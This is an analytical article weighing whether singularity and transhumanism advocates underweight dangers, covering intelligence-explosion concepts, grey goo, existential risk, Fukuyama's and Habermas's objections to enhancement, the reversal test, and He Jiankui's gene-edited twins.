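# Whether advocates of the singularity and transhumanism underweight the dangers

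## What the singularity and transhumanism are, and what underweighting a danger means

Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to exceed human biological limits on lifespan, intellect and well-being. The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technical change, usually driven by machine intelligence, becomes too fast or too deep to foresee. Critics tend to treat the two as one creed, although the first is a view about what people ought to do and the second is a forecast. Many of the same people have promoted both ideas since the late 1980s, often on the same mailing lists and at the same conferences.

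Critics of the singularity and transhumanism say that advocates make too little of the dangers. Testing that claim requires first defining "the dangers" and "too little", because each can mean several things that barely overlap.

### Transhumanism

The word "transhumanism" goes back at least to Julian Huxley, a biologist and the first director-general of UNESCO. He wrote in *Transhumanism* (1957, reprinted 2015) that the human species could "transcend itself" in its entirety, with "man remaining man". Huxley wanted better education, better towns, slower population growth and techniques of spiritual development, and the essay contains almost no technology. It is also an early example of how a believer can handle a downside. Huxley expected the change to begin by destroying the ideas and institutions that stood in its way, and he dealt with this in two sentences, writing that the process would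 start unpleasantly and "end by being beneficent".

The philosopher Max More coined the term "transhumanism" again in 1990, before Huxley's use of it had come to light. *The Philosophy of Transhumanism* (More, 2013) repeats his original definition of it as philosophies that seek to carry the evolution of intelligent life "beyond its currently human form" through science and technology. Under this definition, humans become posthuman rather than remaining human, with capacities far exceeding those of any present human.

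Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, is more modest. Bostrom (2005), in *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, describes the agenda as making enhancements "safely available to all persons". He discusses radical possibilities such as uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, but says that transhumanism does not depend on their being feasible. Technologies that already exist or soon might, such as memory drugs, prosthetics and genetic engineering, could between them transform the human condition. (The most disputed kind of genetic engineering is heritable genome editing, which changes the DNA of eggs, sperm or embryos so that descendants inherit the change.)

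Advocates and critics disagree about whether transhumanists think progress is inevitable. The question matters here because someone who is sure of a good outcome has little reason to study how it might fail. Among advocates, More denies that transhumanists believe this and says that the technologies could cause damage, intended or not. The critical entry on transhumanism in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology attributes to the movement a belief in the "inevitable and exponential acceleration of technoscience". Torres (2009), a transhumanist at the time, gives the critics some support in *Rational Capitulationism*, which found progress to be a "default background assumption" of transhumanist writing, regardless of the movement's official statements. It seems that transhumanist doctrine allows for disaster but that some of its adherents have not taken the possibility into account.

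Torres later turned against the movement and, with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism (More's version of transhumanism), singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements do share people and money. David Wood, a British futurist who belongs to several of them, objects to the acronym in Mindplex's *Against Contractionism*, arguing that a hostile reader can find someone in any of the communities who has said something frightening and then attribute the remark to everyone else.

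### Three meanings of "singularity"

The singularity metaphor comes from the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about technical progress "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". Later writers have used the word for at least three separate claims.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and author, uses "the singularity" to mean accelerating change. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, a chapter of a book by Wood, quotes his description of a period in which technical change becomes so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. His evidence is exponential trends, above all in computing. On an exponential curve each doubling takes as long as the last, so the curve gets very steep but never reaches infinity. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate rises with size, so the curve reaches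 infinity at a finite date. In the simplest case a quantity *x* grows by *kx*² per unit of time (exponential growth would give *kx*), and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes 20 years, the next takes 10 and the one after that 5, and infinitely many doublings fit into 40 years. Only the hyperbolic curve has a singularity in the mathematician's sense, so the word is a figure of speech when applied to exponential growth.

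Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used "singularity" to mean a limit on how far ahead people can predict. In 1983 he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, beyond which no one can extrapolate. Forecasters predict what other people will do partly by imagining themselves in their place, and this fails when the others are far cleverer. In 1993 Vinge listed four possible routes to such intelligence: single computers, networks of computers, close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

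In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design still better machines. Researchers now call this mechanism recursive self-improvement. The expected result is superintelligence, a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.

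One can hold any of these claims without the others. Kurzweil's trends could continue smoothly for a century, with no jump when machines start designing machines, and his many detailed forecasts make sense only if the future is at least partly predictable. Vinge's limit to foresight doesn't require a trend or a self-improving machine. If geneticists slowly produced people far cleverer than anyone alive, nobody today could say what those people would want. Good's argument doesn't require earlier acceleration, because one sufficiently able machine would start the loop even after decades of technological stagnation. Someone who believes in the explosion may also doubt the limit to foresight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an independent scholar, has tried to work out how to give a superintelligence goals that people would endorse, and anyone who attempts that must think some features of the outcome are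 predictable.

Transhumanism doesn't depend on any of the three claims. More says that no specific prediction is essential to it, and Bostrom reports that transhumanists are divided on whether AI will bring any sudden change. Someone can also expect an intelligence explosion without being a transhumanist, and even dread it. So critics have to say which claim they dispute. For example, Wood concedes that the shrinking of transistors has slowed recently, which weakens dates predicted from hardware trends but doesn't affect Good's argument.

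None of the claims settles whether the outcome would be good. In *Vico's Singularity*, the political scientist Henry Farrell traces both sides of Silicon Valley's quarrel over AI to Vinge. One side expects machines to crush civilisation, and the other expects an AI-assisted humanity to spread through the cosmos.

### Three dangers

The obvious danger is that the technology works and does harm, by accident or on purpose. At the extreme, this is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Most of the famous warnings are about this.

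Another worry is that belief in the technology does harm whether or not the technology ever works. *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), from AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that scrutinises automated decision-making, applies this worry to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the whole range of intellectual tasks. It describes how a speculative future comes to be treated as certain and then constrains all other policy. Perry World House's *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* finds a military version in a book by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors, who assume that AGI will be decisive between states and that states will therefore rush to get it first. A race that starts from that assumption can be dangerous even if nobody ever builds AGI.

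Finally, the technology may fail after drawing money and attention from other problems. Wood, himself a believer, complains in Transpolitica's *The Singularity Shadow* that hype leads people to squander money on companies with nothing lasting to deliver. He also criticises a "preoccupation" that treats climate change and weapons of mass destruction as distractions, on the assumption that superintelligence will solve them. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of later revival, has already had failures on a small scale. Bostrom recounts that two early cryonics organisations went bankrupt and let the bodies in their care thaw.

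These worries are separate criticisms. As the technology becomes more likely to arrive, the expected harm from its working rises and the expected waste from its failing falls. Harm from belief depends mostly on how many people believe and how firmly. A critic who thinks AGI is a fantasy and a critic who thinks it will kill everyone therefore disagree more than either may notice, and evidence against one critic's view will tend to strengthen the other's.

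### Four ways to underweight a danger

To underweight a danger is to give it less influence on belief or action than the evidence and one's own stated values call for. The definition includes stated values so that critics cannot prove the charge merely by caring about different things. The organised transhumanist movement has set itself a demanding standard. The March 2009 version of the Transhumanist Declaration refers to "serious risks, especially from the misuse of new technologies". It asks governments and others to treat reducing existential risk as an urgent priority and fund it heavily, and it expresses concern for all people now alive and for future generations.

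A crude way to weigh a danger is to multiply its probability by the number of people it would hurt and by how much each of them counts, then act on the result. Someone can make a mistake before this calculation, at two points within it, or after it.

One way to underweight a danger is to ignore it altogether. This is the easiest failing to check, because it only requires reading what people wrote. Max More partly admits that transhumanists did this in the movement's early years, when they had to persuade a sceptical public that the technologies were plausible at all and stressed the attractions. He adds that they never entirely ignored risk.

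It is harder to show that advocates give the danger too low a probability, because there is no record of past intelligence explosions to compare with. But a critic can show that the low figure rests on a bad premise. Wood identifies one such premise, that a supremely intelligent system will automatically be supremely ethical. Anyone who accepts this has put the chance of disaster near zero without estimating it. Wood answers that there may be no single correct ethics for the machine to find, and that a system on its way to superintelligence could do great damage while its design was still faulty.

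One can also discount the people who would be hurt. Successionists do this openly, since they think it would be acceptable or good for machines to replace humanity. The disagreement with them is over values, and a sincere successionist does not underweight human extinction by the definition above. Others discount people less deliberately by concentrating on extinction, which makes every smaller disaster look tolerable by comparison. An essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank, argues that the death of a large part of humanity is much more likely than the death of all of it. Wood similarly writes that the threats enthusiasts dismiss could "kill or maim many millions or even billions of humans" without ending civilisation.

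The remaining way to underweight a danger is to name it and not act on it. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* accuses AI executives of this, observing that the loudest prophets of superintelligence are building the systems they warn about. The charge is serious but hard to establish, because a person who gives warning and carries on may believe that stopping would make matters worse. In that case, whether they underweight the danger depends on whether the belief is well founded.

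### Who named the dangers first

The advocates have a good record on the failing that is easiest to check. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer whose ideas More calls especially influential among transhumanists, published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. It was the first book-length account of molecular manufacturing, the construction of objects atom by atom with tiny machines called assemblers. The technology's potential benefits included an end to most disease, cheap space travel and diamonds made from coal.

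Drexler set out the danger in the same book. An assembler that can build almost anything can build a copy of itself, and each copy can do the same. In his illustration, a replicator copies itself in a thousand seconds, so 36 doublings in ten hours would produce more than 68 billion machines. A replicator that could feed on living matter might outcompete bacteria and consume the biosphere, a scenario that became famous as "grey goo". Drexler also acted on the danger by founding the Foresight Institute with Christine Peterson that same year, to prepare the world for the technology and work towards its safe use.

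In 2004 Drexler revised the warning. He and Chris Phoenix argued in the journal *Nanotechnology* that manufacturers would not need free-living replicators, because a factory with fixed machinery that depended on special supplies could do the same work and could not spread out of control. They thought dangerous replicators would be difficult to build and offer little benefit, but still favoured banning them. They worried more about weapons and an arms race.

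Drexler had a motive to play down a danger that had become embarrassing, because mainstream nanotechnology was by then a large business and people in it wanted distance from him. But he gave an engineering reason, and he moved his concern to another danger instead of dropping it. The chemist Richard Smalley objected more broadly that non-biological assemblers were impossible. If Smalley was right, assemblers will produce neither the grey goo nor the cures.

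Vinge (1993) opens *The Coming Technological Singularity* by predicting that superhuman intelligence will end the human era and asking, "can events be guided so that we may survive?" He considered the physical extinction of humanity possible. He thought the singularity was unavoidable because people compete and the technology permits it, but he believed people could set the initial conditions and so make the outcome less hostile. If the singularity is unavoidable, a ban is useless, so his warning can only be advice about how to proceed.

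Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, drew the opposite conclusion. In "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", published in *Wired* in 2000, he called on researchers to give up work in AI, nanotechnology and genetics that was too dangerous to pursue. He argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and the resources of a state, while the new technologies required mainly knowledge and their products could copy themselves, so a small group might do damage that only governments could do before. Joy took much of this argument from the enthusiasts, and a conversation with Kurzweil had prompted his thinking, but he brought the argument to a mass audience and added the call to stop.

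Kurzweil agreed that the technologies were dangerous but opposed giving up whole fields of research. He argued that doing so would forfeit cures for people who were already suffering, would take something like a totalitarian state to enforce, and would drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would do it. He proposed giving up only narrower areas, such as replicators that can survive in the wild, and spending much more on defences. Bostrom records that several of Joy's other critics argued similarly. Joy and Kurzweil therefore agreed that the danger was real but disagreed about whether a ban would reduce it. This is a question of fact, but neither had much evidence. Joy needed to show that a ban could hold across rival countries, and Kurzweil needed to show that defence would keep up with attack.

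Bostrom introduced the general concept of existential risk in 2002, defining it as a risk that threatens either to wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or to "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Nanotechnology and superintelligence ranked high in his catalogue of such risks. He thought it misguided to put the overall chance of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, which suggests that he neither ignored danger nor played it down. But for a transhumanist, humanity's potential includes becoming posthuman, so a permanent and effective ban on enhancement could itself count as an existential catastrophe. A critic who would welcome such a ban can accept every probability in Bostrom's catalogue and still disagree with him about what counts as a catastrophe.

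In 2009, Torres credited transhumanists with most of the literature on existential risk, but noted that they had also produced some visions of the future that seemed rather implausibly utopian. Drawing on Bostrom's paper, Torres also said that the number of scenarios that could end civilisation had grown alarmingly, from about one at the end of the Second World War to about 23. Some of that growth must reflect more people looking for such scenarios. Torres still endorsed transhumanism, arguing that giving up entire technologies was wholly implausible.

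This shows that the movement's leading writers have not ignored the danger, but it is much weaker evidence about their readers. Wood criticises the wider movement as an insider, and Danaylov (2022) introduces him as a singularitarian in *David Wood on the Singularity Principles*. Under the heading "Singularity risk complacency", Wood describes enthusiasts who know that AGI could end in disaster but prefer not to discuss it. They hope it will come soon enough to cure the diseases of ageing before particular people die. They fear that talk of disaster will bring regulation and delay, so they offer glib reassurance or try to make what they call "doomsday scenarios" look ridiculous.

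According to Wood, these people are not ignorant, but want a benefit for particular individuals, perhaps including themselves, and would impose the risk on everyone. This comes closest to discounting the people who would be hurt. His complaint is limited as evidence because he names and quotes nobody and does not say how common the attitude is, though he is well placed to observe it. In Transpolitica's *Denying the Singularity*, he also accuses critics of using the enthusiasts' worst statements as an excuse to dismiss the whole subject.

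Some insiders think the movement now worries too much. The IEET essay calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit", since it treats risk only as a threat, never as an opportunity. More takes a middle position. He welcomes a clear view of the risks but warns that dwelling on catastrophe can make it seem inevitable. He also reports that even the more risk-minded transhumanists, unlike Joy, expect that trying to block technology would increase the danger. When More returned to the subject in 2023, Wood (2023) objected in *The rise of AI* that More had reduced the options to two, stopping advanced AI or hurrying towards it. Wood would rather regulate it, and he points to car safety, pasteurised milk and the phasing-out of the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, where governments constrained an industry without shutting it down.

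## Fukuyama's charge that enhancement would end equal rights

Drexler and Joy feared accidents and weapons. Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist who sat on the US President's Council on Bioethics, feared what would happen if enhancement worked as its advocates hoped. In 2004 the magazine *Foreign Policy* asked eight policy intellectuals which idea would most threaten human welfare if people embraced it, and he chose transhumanism. Fukuyama (2004), in *Transhumanism*, argued roughly as follows:

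1. Equal rights rest on the belief that everyone shares a human essence, which matters far more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence.
2. Transhumanists want to modify that essence.
3. People who have made themselves superior will claim superior rights over those left behind.
4. Societies will reach this point by small steps, each of which looks reasonable at the time.

Fukuyama makes his point about superior rights by asking what rights enhanced people will claim and what rights they will possess. His argument holds only if they would claim more rights than other people, because otherwise equality would survive enhancement.

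Fukuyama draws his evidence that rights depend on a shared essence from American history. When Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1776 that all men are created equal, the phrase left out women and black people. Advanced societies learned "slowly and painfully" that being human is enough to entitle a person to legal and political equality. Fukuyama thinks enhancement would put that equality at risk even inside rich countries, where people who saw others move ahead might feel compelled to enhance themselves too. He expects the threat to be worse for citizens of the poorest countries, who probably couldn't afford the technology.

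Fukuyama also makes an argument that doesn't involve rights, which is that good and bad human traits come as a package. People who were never violent could not defend themselves, people with no sense of exclusivity would not be loyal to those close to them, and people who never felt jealousy would never feel love. Changing one trait would therefore change others, with results nobody can foresee. This would be a problem even if everyone received the same enhancement at the same time.

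### Bostrom's reply

Nick Bostrom answered within months in *Transhumanism: The World's Most Dangerous Idea?* (2004). He reduces Fukuyama's argument about rights to three assumptions: that a unique human essence exists, that only beings who have it deserve equal rights, and that enhancement would remove it.

He argues against the existence of a human essence by pointing out that the human gene pool is always changing and that humans closely resemble the other great apes. But he thinks Fukuyama's argument fails even if there is an essence. Suppose a visitor from space was conscious and could act morally. Nobody would deny her moral standing because she lacked a human essence, so having one cannot be a condition for having rights. A defender of Fukuyama might define the essence more broadly, for example as the capacity for moral agency. But longer life, better memory and more control over one's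 emotions would not remove that capacity, and might strengthen it.

The reply is that no single definition of the human essence makes both of Fukuyama's premises true. If the essence is something narrow and biological, enhancement might change it, but rights don't depend on it. Enhancement would not change an essence broad enough for rights to depend on. This seems right as moral philosophy.

However, Fukuyama wrote that equality rests on the *belief* in a shared essence. Bostrom quotes the sentence and then argues about whether the essence is real. A belief can support an institution whether or not it is true, much as banknotes keep their value while people expect others to accept them. On this reading, Fukuyama is making a political prediction that once some people are visibly superior, they will stop regarding the rest as equals. Showing that they would be wrong to do so doesn't rebut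 that prediction.

*In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (Bostrom, 2005) comes closer to addressing this version of the worry. Fukuyama warned in a 2002 book that giving up the idea of a unique human dignity would be dangerous. Bostrom replies that this assumes a fixed amount of moral status, so that granting some to posthumans would take it from infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. Western societies have extended full status to men without property, to women and to non-white people, with no matching loss elsewhere. He sees no reason they could not extend it again.

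The history is accurate, but it supports him less than he suggests. In each of those cases a powerful group admitted people it had excluded, whereas Fukuyama fears that a newly powerful group will exclude people who already belong. The strong have sometimes come to respect the weak, which is mildly encouraging about posthumans, but the same history shows that they went centuries without doing so.

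### Power and unequal access

George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi, whom Bostrom quotes, expected worse than lost rights. They argued in 2002 that posthumans would probably see ordinary humans as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary humans might strike first to avoid being enslaved or killed. They wanted the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity.

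Bostrom replies that modern societies already contain people of very unequal strength, health and talent, and that laws and institutions stop them from enslaving each other. He also doubts that enhancement would produce two separate species. He expects a continuum of people modified in different ways and to different degrees, overlapping with unmodified people. He notes that the tallest nine-tenths of the population could in principle gang up on the shortest tenth but never do.

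Height is a weak comparison because tall people don't control the courts or pass schools and property down to tall children. Enhanced intelligence, if it worked, would help those who had it become the people who write and enforce the laws. A hereditary aristocracy would be a fairer comparison, and aristocracies claimed superior rights for centuries. Bostrom's point about a continuum is stronger, because it is harder to write a law that favours a group with no clear boundary. But his point holds only if access is gradual and widespread.

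He also accepts that ordinary institutions have limits. He says anyone who set out to create or become a being that could take over the planet would have an obligation to make sure it had humane inclinations. He also says a programmer who wanted to launch a superintelligence should have to make a strong case that doing so was safer than the alternative. His reassurance that laws can restrain the strong therefore covers only modest enhancement, and for extreme enhancement he asks for precautions that he doesn't describe.

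Bostrom concedes most of Fukuyama's point about access. In 2004 he wrote that discrimination could favor or harm enhanced people, and that enhancements should be available "as widely and as affordably as possible". In 2005 he added that inequity could become a serious issue and that social problems call for social remedies. His example is greater tolerance, of the kind transsexual people still need from Western societies. Tolerance would help against stigma, but it would not help anyone afford treatment. Bostrom does not explain in either paper who would pay, how long poor countries would wait, or what should happen if the first buyers used their advantage to keep others out.

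*Transhumanists and "Human Dignity"*, a post in the religious magazine First Things, summarised Bostrom as saying that there is nothing to fear from a posthuman future "if we all agree" that its inhabitants have equal dignity. The argument depends on that agreement, and Fukuyama doubted that people would reach it.

Bostrom answers the metaphysical argument well but the political one only in part. The gap is relevant to the charge of underweighting because transhumanists commit themselves to making enhancement available to everyone, so unequal access would be a failure by their own standard. To his credit, Bostrom concedes the danger, but a few lines later he writes that transhumanism's "only real danger" seems to be that people will find it more attractive than Fukuyama's conservatism. This is a joke at the end of a polemic and shouldn't be given too much weight, though a reader who took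 it seriously would conclude that access was a minor matter.

### Habermas on the designed child

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas gives a different account of how enhancement could threaten equality. In Times Higher Education's *Will we be the authors of our lives?*, a reviewer heard echoes of Fukuyama's appeal to human nature in this account. But Habermas's argument is mainly about the relationship between a designer and the person designed, which makes it harder for Bostrom to dismiss with the example of a visitor from space.

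Habermas (2003), in *The Future of Human Nature*, starts from the idea that a moral person acts on her own aims and can say yes or no to other people's claims in her own voice. To do this she has to see herself as the author of her life, and Habermas thinks it helps that no one else controlled how her life began. He borrows from Hannah Arendt, who held that every birth brings someone capable of starting something new.

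Habermas answers the objection that parents shape their children anyway by arguing that upbringing works through reasons, even when the child is too young to follow them. An adolescent whose parents pushed her towards music can later argue with them, understand why they did it and break away. If they instead chose her genome to make her musical and she rejects their plan, she cannot argue with her genes, and her parents' intention remains in her body as a "mute and, in a sense, unanswerable fact". Habermas concludes that she can no longer see herself as "the undivided author of his own life", in the translation's wording.

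He sees no alienation or loss of freedom if the daughter adopts her parents' ambition as her own. His objection concerns children who don't, and parents cannot know in advance whether theirs will. He also allows genetic intervention to prevent extreme evils that almost anyone would want to avoid, because the parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent.

Habermas thinks that equality in law and morality presupposes that no person's dependence on another is irreversible. Children normally outgrow their dependence on their parents, and people who meet as equals could in principle change places. Genetic design would create an irreversible dependence, because a designed person can never change places with her designer.

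Bostrom replies that the daughter has as much choice as she would have had if chance had picked her genes. She might well have more, since health, talent and self-control give people more options than they take away. He recalls that people in the 1970s predicted severe psychological damage in children conceived by in vitro fertilisation, a prediction that proved entirely false. He answers a similar worry from the philosopher Hans Jonas by arguing that later generations will have better technology and could undo any change they disliked.

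Habermas objects to someone else having chosen between the paths, so the number of paths does not matter to his argument. The history of in vitro fertilisation is more relevant, because part of his case depends on how children will feel when they learn about their origins, and philosophers have a poor record of predicting that. The comparison is still imperfect, because those parents used the procedure to have a child, not to choose its talents. Habermas's argument would be much weaker if the changes could be undone in adulthood, but it is hard to see how anyone could undo a gene's effects on a brain that had developed with it.

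Habermas's argument seems weakest where it contrasts genetic enhancement with upbringing. A child's first language and early nutrition shape her for life, and she can't revise either by arguing with her parents. Genes also rarely fix anything as specific as a career. Habermas accepts presumed consent for preventing serious disease, so his opponents can ask why it should stop there. Most people would presumably also consent to a better memory or a stronger immune system, though parents who wanted a concert pianist would have a much weaker case for presuming consent.

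Bostrom disagrees with Fukuyama largely about what will happen, and with Habermas more about what counts as a harm. A transhumanist who has thought through designing a child and still sees nothing wrong with it may be mistaken about ethics, but he has not underweighted a danger in the sense used here.

### Small steps

Fukuyama expects societies to move towards transhumanism gradually, as people "nibble" at tempting products such as mood-altering drugs, muscle-building drugs and genetic screening before birth without noticing the moral cost. Slippery-slope arguments like this one have a bad name because they are easy to make. *Is selecting better than modifying?* (2019), a paper on the ethics of editing embryos, sets out three conditions for such an argument to work. First, the feared end state must be scientifically possible. Second, something must push people from the first step towards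 the last, which the paper calls a "driver", following the argumentation theorist Douglas Walton. Third, laws must be unable to stop the slide at some point in between.

Fukuyama's argument is strongest on why enhancement would spread. If employers and universities reward enhanced people, everyone else has a reason to follow, even if nobody believes in transhumanism. He admits that nobody knows what will become possible. He says almost nothing about why regulation would fail, and he needs to show that it would, since countries routinely permit a drug for patients and forbid it to athletes. Competition between countries might defeat such rules, but Fukuyama doesn't argue this in his short article.

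Advocates of enhancement also make a slippery-slope argument, but they treat the lack of a clear stopping point, which alarms Fukuyama, as a reason to continue. Bostrom observes in a 2005 paper that literacy, clothes and modern medicine might make us look posthuman to a hunter-gatherer, and he sees no deep moral difference between technological and other ways of improving human lives. On this view, someone who accepts vaccines and schools seems to have no principled place to stop.

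McNamee and Edwards (2006), in *Transhumanism, medical technology and slippery slopes*, examine slopes of both kinds. They separate moderate versions of transhumanism from strong ones and find the strong ones more problematic, but they think the charge of moral arbitrariness undermines both. Arbitrariness matters here because calling each step on the slope an improvement requires some idea of what people are improving towards. If the answer is whatever each individual wants, the slope has no stopping place and we can't judge whether the bottom is a good place to be. An advocate can reply that free societies already leave people to decide what a good life is. That's fair for choices that affect only the chooser, but Fukuyama's complaint was about the effect on everyone else.

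### The reversal test

Bostrom went on to ask whether much of the opposition might come from a preference for things as they are. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006), which he wrote with the philosopher Toby Ord, begins with evidence that people often favour an option just because they already have it. In one study, researchers offered Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. Among customers who had reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent preferred their own service and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable kind. It is very unlikely that the two groups' tastes differed enough to explain these results.

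Bostrom and Ord propose a test for status quo bias in arguments about enhancement. When someone opposes increasing a quantity, we ask whether it would be good to decrease it. If she thinks that would also make things worse, she is claiming that the present level is a local optimum, where a small change in either direction does harm. Few points on a curve are local optima, so she owes an explanation of why we are at one. If she has none, we should suspect status quo bias.

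Their main example is intelligence. Suppose a safe, affordable treatment would make people slightly cleverer, and a critic objects that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete harder and invent worse weapons. Almost all critics would also reject making everybody slightly less intelligent. But it would be a remarkable coincidence if human intelligence, which evolution shaped for life on the savanna, were now at exactly the best level for life in modern cities.

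A critic might say that raising intelligence would be disruptive even if the higher level was better. In reply, Bostrom and Ord imagine that a poison enters the water supply and causes mild brain damage. Scientists offset the damage with a permanent gene therapy, which nearly everyone would welcome. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and unless somebody intervenes, people will become more intelligent than ever. A critic who finds it absurd to put poison back in the water to prevent this should find it hard to oppose the same increase when it comes from enhancement alone.

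The test also gives advocates their best reply to Fukuyama's argument about packages of traits. Fukuyama trusts the package because a long evolutionary process produced it. Bostrom and Ord answer that evolution selected for reproduction, not happiness, and under constraints that no longer apply. Larger brains used to demand scarce food and make birth more dangerous, but food is now plentiful in rich countries and surgeons can perform caesarean sections. Bostrom and Ord add that uncertainty about side effects is a reason to forgo an enhancement only if the expected harm exceeds the expected benefit. These replies weaken Fukuyama's claim without refuting it. If jealousy and love really are inseparable, nobody can reduce one and hold the other constant, so a test that varies one quantity at a time will leave out the effect on the other.

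The test has other limits. Bostrom and Ord list inequality and oppression by the enhanced among the objections people raise, but they begin by assuming that the treatment is safe and affordable, and Fukuyama doubts that it would be affordable. Applying the test to inequality itself, measured as the gap in ability between the most and least able, does not solve the problem. Someone who opposes widening the gap will usually be glad to see it narrow, at least if this happens by helping those at the bottom. She is not claiming that the present gap is ideal, so the test gives no reason to suspect her of bias.

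The test is also weaker for large changes, as the paper admits in a footnote. It would be a coincidence if our present level of intelligence were the best of all nearby levels, but much less of one if some level in a wide range around it were better than a distant extreme. Posthumans are by definition a distant extreme. The test therefore supports small steps but gives little guidance about the destination, which is the combination that worried Fukuyama. And because it concerns only consequences, it doesn't address Habermas's objection to the relationship between designer and child.

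Clarke (2016), a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, argues that the test needs modifying, that opponents can meet its burden of proof in a way Bostrom and Ord overlooked, and that it is useful in fewer situations than they think. A simpler limitation matters more here, which is that the test can identify people who overestimate the dangers of enhancement but not people who underestimate them. Bostrom and Ord recognise that their opponents could accuse them of a bias in favour of the new, but someone with that bias would say that raising intelligence is good and lowering it is bad, and would pass the test easily.

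### Sorgner and existential risk

One case of apparent neglect comes from Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's *On Transhumanism: The Most Dangerous Idea in the World?!*, whose subtitle takes up Fukuyama's phrase. The book appeared in German in 2016 and in English in 2020. In *The World's Most Dangerous Idea?*, a commentary that grew out of a 2021 symposium on the book, the philosopher Sven Nyholm finds much of Sorgner's position rather mild. Sorgner wants more money for biotechnology and hopes for further achievements on a par with vaccines and anaesthetics. Nyholm suspects that even Fukuyama could agree with some of that.

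Nyholm objects to Sorgner's treatment of Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, two philosophers who defend a form of enhancement *because* of existential risk. They argue that human emotions evolved for life in small groups and cope badly with problems such as climate change and powerful new technologies, so people may need biomedical help to behave better. Sorgner rejects this conclusion because he thinks moral enhancement would have to be global and coercive, and he cites the Third Reich as a warning. Nyholm shares the worry about coercion but points out that Sorgner says little about the premises. If people are psychologically unfit to handle their technology, that remains a problem whether or not moral enhancement is the solution.

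Nyholm concludes that Sorgner's optimism seemingly leads him to "ignore or at least downplay" such risks, including those from AI. He suggests that being enthusiastic about new technology while saying nothing about whether humans can manage it might itself be the world's most dangerous idea. He also notes that Sorgner often draws on Bostrom's early essays in defence of transhumanism but doesn't engage with *Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI, which was available two years before the German edition of Sorgner's book.

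This is fairly direct evidence of the simplest failing, leaving a danger out. It concerns one author, and Nyholm says explicitly that he is not calling Sorgner reckless. Sorgner does take one danger very seriously, namely that a state will force enhancement on people. David Wood, in the audience at the symposium, objected that Bostrom's early and late work both mix optimism with pessimism. Nyholm agreed, but replied that the optimistic parts of the early essays had drawn the most attention. If so, a reader could learn about transhumanism from its best-known defences and miss the warnings that some of the same people had written. Persson and Savulescu are evidence against generalising too far, since they argue for enhancement because of the danger.

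### *Magnifica Humanitas*

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom discussed fears that posthumans would be degraded or dangerous, but he set aside in a parenthesis the objection that creating them might offend a supernatural being. Religious thinkers have continued to treat human dignity as a central question about technology. Pope Leo XIV's encyclical *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026) concerns safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. Leo signed it on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII addressed the condition of workers in the industrial age.

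Catholic teaching has long held that people have dignity because God created them in his image, whatever their abilities. On that view enhancement could not entitle anyone to superior rights, because rights never depended on ability. Bostrom reaches a similar equality from the opposite premise, that dignity depends on what a being is and what it could become, and not on its origin. He would therefore extend legal rights to all who need them, "flesh or silicon". Either view would protect an unenhanced person from an enhanced one, but only if the enhanced person accepted it. The two views differ on whether something people had built could ever have the same standing, and evidence about the effects of enhancement would not settle that.

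## Gene-edited children and embryo selection

Fukuyama and Habermas argued about designed children before any existed. On 25 November 2018, He Jiankui, an associate professor at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls, Lulu and Nana, from embryos whose DNA he had altered. This was the first known case of heritable genome editing in humans. It was awkward for advocates of enhancement, because he had carried out part of their programme and done it badly.

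### What He Jiankui did

The target was CCR5, a gene for a receptor on white blood cells that HIV usually needs to enter them. Some people have a natural version of the gene, CCR5-Δ32, which lacks 32 letters of DNA and makes no working receptor. *Ethical considerations of gene editing and genetic selection* puts its frequency at about 10 per cent among people of European origin. One copy slows the disease and two copies give strong resistance, although some strains of HIV use another receptor and infect people with two copies.

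The girls' father carried HIV and their mother did not. According to *Getting serious about the challenge of regulating germline gene therapy*, He Jiankui said that the editing had "removed the doorway through which HIV enters". But the girls stood to gain almost nothing medically, because fertility clinics could already help an HIV-positive man father uninfected children, and most people can protect themselves later by avoiding exposure to the virus.

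The editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 cuts both strands of the DNA at a chosen place. The cell often loses or gains a few letters when it rejoins the ends. If a researcher supplies a template, the cell may instead copy in an exact new sequence, but in 2018 it was unclear whether this could work reliably in human embryos. In *Gene-edited babies* (2019), Wang and Yang, two Chinese gene-editing researchers, reviewed the slides that He Jiankui showed at an international summit three days after the announcement. They found no sign that he had tried to reproduce Δ32; he had cut the gene and accepted whatever sequence the repair produced.

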